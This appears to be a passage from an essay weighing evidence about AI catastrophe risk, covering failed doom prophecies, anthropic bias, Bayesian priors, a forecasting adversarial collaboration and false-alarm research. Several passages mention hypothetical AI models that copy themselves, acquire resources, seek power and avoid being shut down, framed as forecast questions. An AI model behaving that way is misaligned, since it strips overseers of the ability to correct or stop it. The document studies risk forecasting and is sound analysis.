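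The argument from failed predictions might be an appeal to a base rate: the world has never ended, so predictions of its end have a very poor record. Alexander points out that the usual examples, such as overpopulation and global cooling, were predictions that a great many people would die, not everyone. Many people have died in disasters such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A base rate also requires a fair count of warnings, and even the researchers who collected 88 alleged false alarms did not have one.

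Someone might also tell the story about coffee as a reminder of a pattern of excessive worry, like the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Such a reminder helps only if we already know which kind of mistake is more common, because someone else can cite tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried about too little. We also learn little from an example that the speaker went looking for, since everybody already knew that there must be at least one.

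Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superintelligent AI is possible.

These objections are very effective against the coffee story but less so against Landau-Taylor, because he gives a reason why the same mistake might keep happening. Unlike a mere list of failed predictions, a reason can apply to a new case, and we can check this one. For AI, the step from "possible" to "soon" has so far held up fairly well for capabilities, which careful forecasters have mostly underestimated, but it remains unproven for catastrophe.

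Some defenders of warnings go further than Alexander and say that the people we laugh at were mostly right. Weaving machines did put weavers out of work. Writing did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, much as Socrates feared. The kings also had some reason to fear coffee houses. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille.

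But these cases are hand-picked too. One could as easily choose a warning that failed, such as the one that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. The warnings that came true were mostly about side effects, which people later judged acceptable given the benefits. They are some evidence that people can foresee who will lose from a new technology, but very little that they can foresee the end of the world.

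### Which past cases resemble AI?

The verdict on AI changes with the reference class.

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end | None came true | Ignore the warnings |
| Warnings by a technology's own builders | Some were true and some false | Look into them |
| Species that met a more capable one | Many died out, some flourished | Expect serious danger |

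Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do nearly any intellectual task, to religious prophecy of the end times. The language is often similar, but Landau-Taylor notes that Christian end-times movements expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, which is a different prediction on different grounds. He also finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but the public did not. Doctors had a fear about technology, but of a smaller harm, suspecting that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad.

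If we count only popular fears that technology or industry would destroy civilisation, we are left with about half a dozen: modern war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The world is still warming, so we don't yet know whether that last fear was wrong. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* finds that the mood of the 1920s closely resembled today's, but adds that the resemblance does not make today's fears baseless.

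**Warnings by builders.** In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and it did. The same year, scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned that other countries would soon have the bomb, and the Soviet Union had it within four years. In 1974 molecular biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments for fear of creating new diseases, but no known epidemic has resulted from such work. The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, said it was safe. An outsider, a man in Hawaii, sued in 2008 because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth, but it has run for years without harm.

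Some of the worry about AI has long come from inside the field. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes the warnings of Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, in the 1950s and 1960s. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues in reply that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. That criticism is fair for some of the dates they gave, such as Hinton's for radiologists. It is less convincing for their views on how a system might fail, which is the kind of knowledge Boisjoly had about the shuttle and his managers lacked. I hand-picked my examples, as others do, so they can't show how often such predictions fail.

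One alarming comparison for AI is with species that met a more capable one. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. Most of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how much of this was due to climate. Other species, such as rats, crows and dogs, have done very well alongside people. Unlike any of these species, people design AI and can test it before using it. The comparison also assumes that AI will outdo people in general and pursue aims of its own, which the two sides dispute.

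We can't determine which of these classes is right by counting. It is more useful to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same causes apply to AI.

### Counting one warning many times

A long list of failed predictions may contain only a few separate mistakes. Landau-Taylor notes that Ehrlich popularised the fear of overpopulation and later became a chief organiser of the nuclear winter campaign. Recht regards *The Limits to Growth* as a more elaborate version of Ehrlich's calculations. If both are right, the predictions of famine, resource exhaustion and nuclear winter are not three independent tests of whether scientists exaggerate.

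Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* judgments all tend to err together, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, their average is only as informative as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, twenty predictions are worth about three.

The same discount applies to people who now warn about AI. Landau-Taylor traces the most organised activism to Yudkowsky, who also inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. If hundreds of people sign a letter after reading the same few authors, their signatures may represent only a handful of independent opinions. Wiener's example shows that the idea has more than one origin, although according to Freethink he also influenced today's worriers. Sceptics copy each other too, and their articles keep citing the same failed predictions, especially Ehrlich's.

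A belief can be true even if the people who hold it all got it from the same source. Most people who think that smoking causes cancer never examined the evidence, but they are right because the original research was good. When many people repeat one argument, we should count it as one argument and then examine it.

### The pasts that nobody could observe

If an earlier catastrophe had killed everybody, nobody would be here to write about failed predictions. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that we can learn very little from the record of doomsday preachers, because we could only notice the times they were wrong.

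The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were writing mainly about natural disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. Each has a 50 per cent chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption, which its people would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. Together with the 500 quiet planets, that makes 550 with people on them, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Anybody who estimated the risk from the histories of inhabited planets would get 9 per cent instead of 50. In general, if *P* is the true chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the estimate will be too low by a factor of

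$$\eta = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

which is 5.5 here. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the error grows without limit.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford accepts this arithmetic but argues that people on any one planet should not raise their estimate of the catastrophe rate because of it. He imagines a catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky green permanently. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But they should not correct for this, because a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

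Volcanoes illustrate the cancellation. Suppose the risk of an eruption on our planet is either 50 or 10 per cent, and we find no eruption in our past. A quiet past has a probability of 0.5 on the dangerous kind of planet and 0.9 on the safer kind, so it favours the safer kind by 1.8 to 1. Among survivors alone, 91 per cent on the dangerous kind and 99 per cent on the safer kind have a quiet past, which favours the safer kind by only 1.09 to 1. But people on the safer kind also have a 91 per cent chance of being alive, compared with 55 per cent on the dangerous kind, a ratio of 1.65 to 1. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.65 gives 1.8 again.

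The main question is therefore whether we may count our own survival as evidence. Crisford's best argument that we may uses a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and lives. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun she had, switching would not lower her chances in the second.

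Crisford calls himself extremely uncertain, and finds that the original argument works under some assumptions about how many inhabited planets there are and which observers we should compare ourselves with. Still, the roulette example seems to me a strong reason to treat survival as evidence. The dispute matters less for AI, because humanity's survival for some 300,000 years is evidence only about dangers it has faced, such as volcanoes, and it has never faced a machine more capable than people. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the ages of planets to put an upper limit on the risk of cosmic disasters without this bias. That method can't be applied to AI, a danger that people have only just begun to create.

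The problem hardly affects estimates for lesser catastrophes. If the chance of survival is 99 per cent and the other figures stay the same, the estimate is too low by only half a per cent. We would still be here to discuss the famines predicted for the 1970s if they had happened, so our survival does not excuse the failed predictions. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so if such wars were common, most people would be living in the aftermath of one. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real but limited evidence about the risk.

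### Dates and adaptation

The failed predictions do justify distrust of confident dates. Grew, Morgenthau and Ehrlich all identified real dangers but were far too sure of what would happen or when. Forecasters of AI are often more careful. After readers took its title as a firm prediction, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been only its authors' most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates at all. Landau-Taylor and Mueller both complain that such caution means nobody can ever prove the forecaster wrong.

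The record is also a reason to distrust arguments that ignore how people will respond. Before 1939 people expected poison gas to annihilate whole cities, but armies almost never used it in battle during the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation. But such responses can fail. Fear of another war helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the great powers' navies, and neither prevented the war.

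Yudkowsky argues that adaptation will fail because people must get the goals of a superintelligent system right on the first attempt, and a mistake would kill everyone who might have corrected it. Failed forecasts of famine can't settle whether he is right. That depends on whether weaker systems go wrong early enough, and in similar enough ways, for engineers to learn from them.

Incentives also differ. Farmers and parents had their own reasons to do what made Ehrlich wrong. Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what rich companies are already trying to build. He means this as a criticism of the forecasters, but it also makes past failed predictions less reassuring, since nobody was spending trillions of dollars to bring about a famine. AI companies do have reasons to avoid disasters, which would drive away customers and invite regulation,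 but each company also loses ground to its rivals when it slows down.

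## What starting probability does the evidence justify?

Failed predictions of doom can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they might supply a prior, or starting probability. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each new piece of evidence. It is simplest in odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2. It doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of about 33 per cent.

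The next three examples use invented figures. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

### Twenty warnings and no disaster

No evidence can raise a starting probability of exactly zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Someone who started at zero would have to stay there even after a machine had killed half of humanity. Dividing hits by warnings can lead to this problem. If 20 people had warned that something would soon destroy civilisation, and all 20 were wrong, this method would give the next warning a zero probability of being right. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* runs into the same problem when it argues that, because humans have never gone extinct, estimates of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero".

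The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this problem. It treats every possible hit rate *p* as equally likely at first, then weights each by how well it fits the record. After *n* warnings and no hits, the chance that the next one is right is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If none of 20 past warnings came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting probability of 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. If none of 100 came true, it gives 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on what we count.

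| What we count | Hits | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines more capable than people | 0 of 0 | 50% |
| Twenty warnings that copy each other so much that they are worth three | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Popular fears that technology would end civilisation, leaving out global warming | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Twenty warnings, if Baldwin's counts as right because the war came | 1 of 20 | 9% |
| Twenty independent warnings | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
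| A hundred independent warnings | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Years of human existence, applied to the next 75 years | 0 of 300,000 | 0.025% |

The first row shows that the rule starts from a 50 per cent chance when there is no evidence. That is hard to defend, since one could as easily divide the future into catastrophe, great benefit and little change, and start with a one-third chance of each.

With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on the rule used to calculate it. A common alternative to Laplace's rule adds half an imaginary hit and half an imaginary miss to the record, instead of one of each, and gives a probability of 2.4 per cent when none of 20 warnings has come true. Someone who already believed that such warnings come true once in 1,000 times, as firmly as if she had checked 1,000 of them, would lower her estimate only to 1 in 1,020.

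### What one warning adds

For the second example, suppose that 1 per cent of new technologies lead to disaster. People warn about 90 per cent of the disastrous ones and 30 per cent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A warning therefore raises the odds of disaster from 1:99 to 3:99, and the probability from 1 to 2.9 per cent. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 are disastrous and 90 of those attract warnings, but so do 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

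In this example, 97 per cent of warnings are false, yet each warning correctly triples the odds of disaster. The chance that 20 warnings in a row are all false is about 55 per cent. So a list of 20 false warnings shows only that disasters are rare or that warnings are common, not that warnings are worthless.

If people warned about 30 per cent of technologies whether or not they were dangerous, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a warning would leave the probability of danger at the base rate of 1 per cent rather than lower it to zero. The absence of a warning would also leave it at 1 per cent. When warnings are informative, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 70, or one-seventh, and lowers the probability to about 0.14 per cent. A sceptic who argues that people predict doom about everything therefore can't treat the absence of a warning as reassuring.

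The 4.5 per cent in the first example is already the chance of disaster given that somebody has warned of it, so tripling the odds because of the warning would mistakenly count the warning twice.

### Correcting an estimate for bias

In the third example, a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. If we know she tends to give half the right odds, we should double them, which gives 2 to 19, or 9.5 per cent. If she tends to give twice the right odds, we should halve them, which gives 1 to 38, or 2.6 per cent. Correcting the odds is safer than correcting the probability, because doubling a probability of 60 per cent gives 120 per cent, which is impossible, while doubling its odds gives 75 per cent.

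We need her record to know how large the correction should be. If she gave 400 similar hazards a 5 per cent chance each and 38 of them (9.5 per cent) happened, doubling her odds is well justified. If she has made only 20 such forecasts and 2 of the hazards happened, the rate is about the same, but an unbiased forecaster would see at least 2 out of 20 happen about 26 per cent of the time.

We also need to know whether she has already corrected for exaggeration. Perhaps she first thought of 9.5 per cent, then halved the odds to get 5 per cent because she knows that people exaggerate. A reader who halves the odds again for the same reason will get 2.6 per cent.

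### Two groups 200-fold apart

Doubling or halving the odds is a small change compared with the disagreements between real forecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI at under 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, chosen because the organisers expected them to say more than 10 per cent.

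The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their minds. They and the organisers suggested about 250, and everybody made quick forecasts on the best 33.

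| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI that outdoes people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severely bad outcome from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
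| A severely bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

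If we doubled the sceptics' final odds and halved the concerned group's, their estimates would be 0.24 and 11 per cent, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 52. The gap is this large partly because of how the organisers recruited people, so it doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general. But it shows that careful people can discuss the same arguments for weeks and still hold estimates that no modest correction for bias would reconcile.

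Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them and asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### What explained the gap

The two groups understood each other's arguments. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned group gave much the same list for each.

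Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

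The forecasts of two participants, whom the researchers call Flint and Riley, suggest why. If METR found these abilities, Flint, a sceptic, would go from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent, and Riley, from the concerned group, would go from 30 to 35 per cent. These changes imply nearly the same likelihood ratio, about 1.2 for Flint and 1.3 for Riley, so the two roughly agree about how much the evidence would mean. Their disagreement is about the starting probability, and evidence that multiplies both people's odds by the same number leaves it intact.

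Much of the gap was about timing and severity. For any severely bad outcome (extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being), the groups' odds differed by a factor of 6.5 for the period to 2100 but only 1.6 for the next 1,000 years. Most of the sceptics thought that AI would take much longer to surpass people at everything, that killing everyone would be hard, and that society would respond in time. The groups' closer agreement about the next millennium means that most sceptics weren't relying on a general belief that AI is harmless. It is weak evidence that either group is right, since nobody has shown skill at forecasting so far ahead.

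The rest came from differences that were not specific to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. The sceptics also saw extinction as a long chain of events that all had to happen, while some of the concerned group saw survival that way. With five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening, the probability of catastrophe is 3 per cent if catastrophe requires all five and 97 per cent if survival does, though real steps are unlikely to be independent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on a popular podcast, also finds that people differ more over causes and predictions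 than over morals.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start with the same prior, and each knows the other's conclusion and knows that both know it. The theorem does not apply to these two groups because they started with different priors, and it gives no way to choose the right prior.

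Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament may have arisen because forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when they have little fear of being embarrassed by the results. People with strong fears about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That fits the explanation, but they would also have done this if they sincerely expected the danger to arrive late. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which is a clearer mistake, though it concerns other people's views rather than AI itself.

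### Combining the estimates

Someone who can't choose between the two groups might want to combine their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. The plain average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives odds equivalent to 1.7 per cent.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives another example, in which one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15 per cent and another at 20, each using independent evidence. If both started from 50 per cent to represent ignorance, their evidence points against catastrophe, and the combined estimate is 4.2 per cent. If both started from 1 per cent, each must have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and the combined estimate is 81 per cent. An estimate is therefore hard to use without knowing where the forecaster started.

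A single percentage can also hide how much the forecaster knows. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. The visible sides show one star and two blanks, so at least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. A forecaster who judges by the visible sides will say the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Someone who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would give the same answer, but only the first forecaster might need to change it when a hidden side was revealed. Lohn suggests asking experts how likely they think a catastrophe is, and also how strong the evidence is for and against it.

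### Should we correct upward or downward?

Raising an estimate because people are optimistic, or lowering it because they are pessimistic, is the kind of correction described in the third example. We can justify either one only if someone has measured the size of the bias, on similar questions, in the people whose estimate we want to correct.

Some evidence suggests that people err toward optimism. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risks cites research from 1962 which found that people on flood plains worry about losses no larger than those in recent floods. In Garrett and Sharot's experiments, people gave more weight to good news about their own risks than to bad. Neither finding provides a factor for adjusting an estimate of AI risk. The people studied were mostly householders and volunteers, not forecasters, and Garrett and Sharot did not find an unexplained bias for risks to the whole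 population. Forecasters have measurably underestimated AI's test scores, but that error is a poor basis for adjusting their estimates of long-run risk, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to those estimates.

Correcting a risk estimate upward makes most sense when developers judge the safety of their own system. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* argues that a team without good scientific tests may rely on intuition and become too confident, for example because it has already invested so much. NASA's managers were overconfident in this way, putting the odds of losing a shuttle about 1,500 times lower than the programme's eventual loss rate. But we can't infer the size of an AI company's error from NASA's, and some of the highest estimates of AI risk come from people who work at AI companies.

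The evidence for pessimism is no easier to apply. Surveys about moral decline measured what people think of strangers, not how they forecast disasters. Failed predictions of doom are more relevant, but most came without probabilities, and nobody has a fair count of them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every danger. They might have had better judgment, or they might have assumed that others agreed with them and predicted well because their own views were common.

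Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument for distrusting high estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Any exaggeration might also go unnoticed. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, but one might never report less than 1 per cent. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell from their overall scores which was better.

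That figure depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, probably none would happen. We would expect five if the forecasts were right, so seeing none would be good evidence that the forecaster was exaggerating. But nobody has 500 independent dangers comparable to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't check forecasts about it. For the same reason, we don't know how far to lower them.

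They also argue that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because a common scoring method imposes an infinite penalty for giving a zero chance to something that then happens. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of a range. But the method rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent should say 0.505 per cent, which is about half the top of the range. This is not an exaggeration, even though it is about 50 times the bottom.

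Either default could also be right for one person and wrong for another. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, points out that biases can affect both the analyst who issues a warning and the policymaker who judges it. If the analyst exaggerates and the policymaker is complacent, lowering every estimate will correct the analyst's error and worsen the policymaker's. When nobody has measured the bias, it is better to leave an estimate unchanged and treat it as less certain.

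### When evidence should outweigh the prior

Given the evidence about past warnings and human bias, a careful person could start with a probability of AI catastrophe anywhere from about 0.1 to 10 per cent. The evidence counts against starting at zero or near certainty, but it doesn't justify one number within that range. The odds at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 111, so the choice of starting point matters until much stronger evidence arrives.

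Such evidence has to be likely if one view is true and very unlikely if the other is. For example, losing at least two space shuttles in 135 flights was about 430,000 times as probable on the engineers' estimate of the risk as on the managers'. Someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure that the managers were right, and considered only those two estimates, should have become 99.8 per cent sure that the engineers were.

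Nothing known about AI is comparable so far. With the figures invented earlier, the break-ins of 2026 had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would move the two priors only from 0.1 to 0.16 per cent and from 10 to 15 per cent. The participants in the adversarial collaboration expected somewhat more from their best cruxes. To illustrate how informative these were, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic whose probability would rise from 1 to 3.4 per cent on learning the answer to one, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Four such findings, if independent, would multiply the odds by 150 and raise the median sceptic's probability from 0.12 to about 15 per cent. They probably wouldn't be independent, since an AI that seeks power is also more likely to avoid being shut down.

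People would also have to agree on what the evidence means. Ten of the 22 participants said they would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year, eight said they would lower it, and four said they would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. The sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies, while the concerned group wanted to see progress in making AI systems safe. The evidence one group asked for might therefore not persuade the other.

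## Should the cost of being wrong change which way one leans?

Someone who can only narrow the probability of an AI catastrophe to between 0.1 and 10 per cent may still be able to decide what to do by comparing the harm each kind of error would do. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody burns toast is a nuisance, but a family can die if it stays silent during a fire. Manufacturers therefore make alarms sensitive and accept that most alerts will be false. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as coughing, vomiting and panic, so often start when nothing is wrong.

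### The arithmetic of a false alarm

Nesse imagines an animal that hears a noise and must decide whether to run. Running costs 100 calories, and staying put when there is a lion costs 10,000. We can work out when to run by comparing the two possible errors. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct alarm, and *p* the probability of a lion. Staying put has an expected cost of *pM* and running has one of (1 − *p*)*F*, so the animal should run when

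$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 per cent chance of danger. The threshold is the same in the lion example, where running needlessly uses 100 calories and failing to run from a real lion loses 9,900 calories more than running would have.

At exactly 1 per cent, 99 alarms in 100 are false, and running costs the same on average as staying put. At 2 per cent, running from 100 noises costs 10,000 calories and ignoring them costs 20,000. Running is then clearly the better policy, though 98 of the 100 alarms are false. (Nesse writes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms, but that is true only if every noise is right at the threshold. An animal that also hears unmistakable roars will be right more often.)

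### Why people might be both fearful and hopeful

Nesse's principle is about defences in general. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply similar reasoning to human judgment and call it error management theory. They argue that where one kind of error repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection favoured a bias toward the less harmful error.

In their main example, a walker sees something long and thin in the grass, in a place where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. Suppose that missing a snake is 50 times as bad as jumping away from a stick. The walker should jump if the likelihood ratio (the chance that a snake would look like this, divided by the chance that a stick would) is above 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. So the walker should jump even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like this. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the ratio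 would have to be above 9.

The same reasoning can favour optimism. A woman who wrongly thinks she could get a better job wastes a few evenings on applications, while one who wrongly thinks she couldn't may miss a much better career. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be too fearful of harm from outside and too hopeful about what they can achieve. They cite a review of more than 70 studies in nine countries that found people hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about their countries. They also cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to be in a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

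The theory has more trouble explaining how people judge their risk of illness. A missed illness can be fatal, so the theory predicts that people will overestimate their risk, yet they tend to underestimate it. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are really overestimating how well they can prevent illness. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both worry and complacency about the same danger is hard to test.

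Error management theory gives little idea of which way people should err about a new kind of catastrophe. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes more easily than electrical outlets, although outlets are now the greater danger. Natural selection can adjust fears only to dangers that recur and leave survivors, so it cannot have adjusted them to human extinction.

### Caution without exaggeration

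Haselton and Nettle count people as believing something if they behave as if it were true. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this confuses belief with action. They imagine that George Clooney will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance she will be interested. If 2 per cent of women are interested, and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets and 98 per cent will turn him down. His behaviour will look overconfident even though his belief about his chances is accurate.

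McKay and Efferson think that when one error is more harmful than the other, people have reason to act cautiously but not to hold an inflated belief. Someone who hears an object approaching does best to judge correctly when it will arrive, and then get ready early. A mistaken belief can be useful only if something prevents people from forming an accurate one, such as when accurate calculation would take too much brainpower. They think this may happen, but that defenders of the theory have to show that it does.

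In public argument, people have good reason to keep the probability of a disaster separate from the harm it would do. Suppose engineers think a dam has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing this week, and evacuation is worthwhile above 1 per cent. An official who dreads failing to warn residents announces a 5 per cent chance. The 1 per cent threshold already allows for how terrible it would be to stay and have the dam fail, so the official has counted that harm twice, and residents who apply the threshold leave when they should have stayed.

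A false figure also misleads residents whose own thresholds are higher or lower than 1 per cent. An official who announces 0.05 per cent to avoid a panic makes the opposite mistake. For AI, "the chance is 2 per cent" and "2 per cent is enough to justify a pause" are separate claims, and people can check or dispute each one only if the speaker states them separately.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

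The harm from a false alarm may include its effect on the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good test, because about three in four in the United States are false. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that Americans spent 234 million hours, worth $2.7 billion, under warnings each year between 1996 and 2004.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because the data did not show whether anyone had ignored a warning.

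Later studies asked people what they did. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But about 65 per cent of respondents thought there were few or no false alarms in their area, and the actual rate did not predict their answers. If people didn't notice the false alarms, something else about those counties may explain why fewer took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

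*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The true rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, although about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to later warnings. An agency that warns less often to protect its reputation may therefore harm it by missing more tornadoes.

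People who don't take shelter may also have nowhere to go. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to shelter, and neither of the mobile-home parks where people died had a storm shelter. But interviews with survivors can't show how the people who died responded.

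The Weather Service seems to have raised its warning threshold around 2012. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports that forecasters warned of 70 per cent of tornadoes in advance in 2011 but only 50 per cent in 2016. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025) found that the service had met its target for false alarms in nine of the last 12 years, but had consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and warning of them early enough. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit, even if that meant more misses. But the 2009 paper had concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

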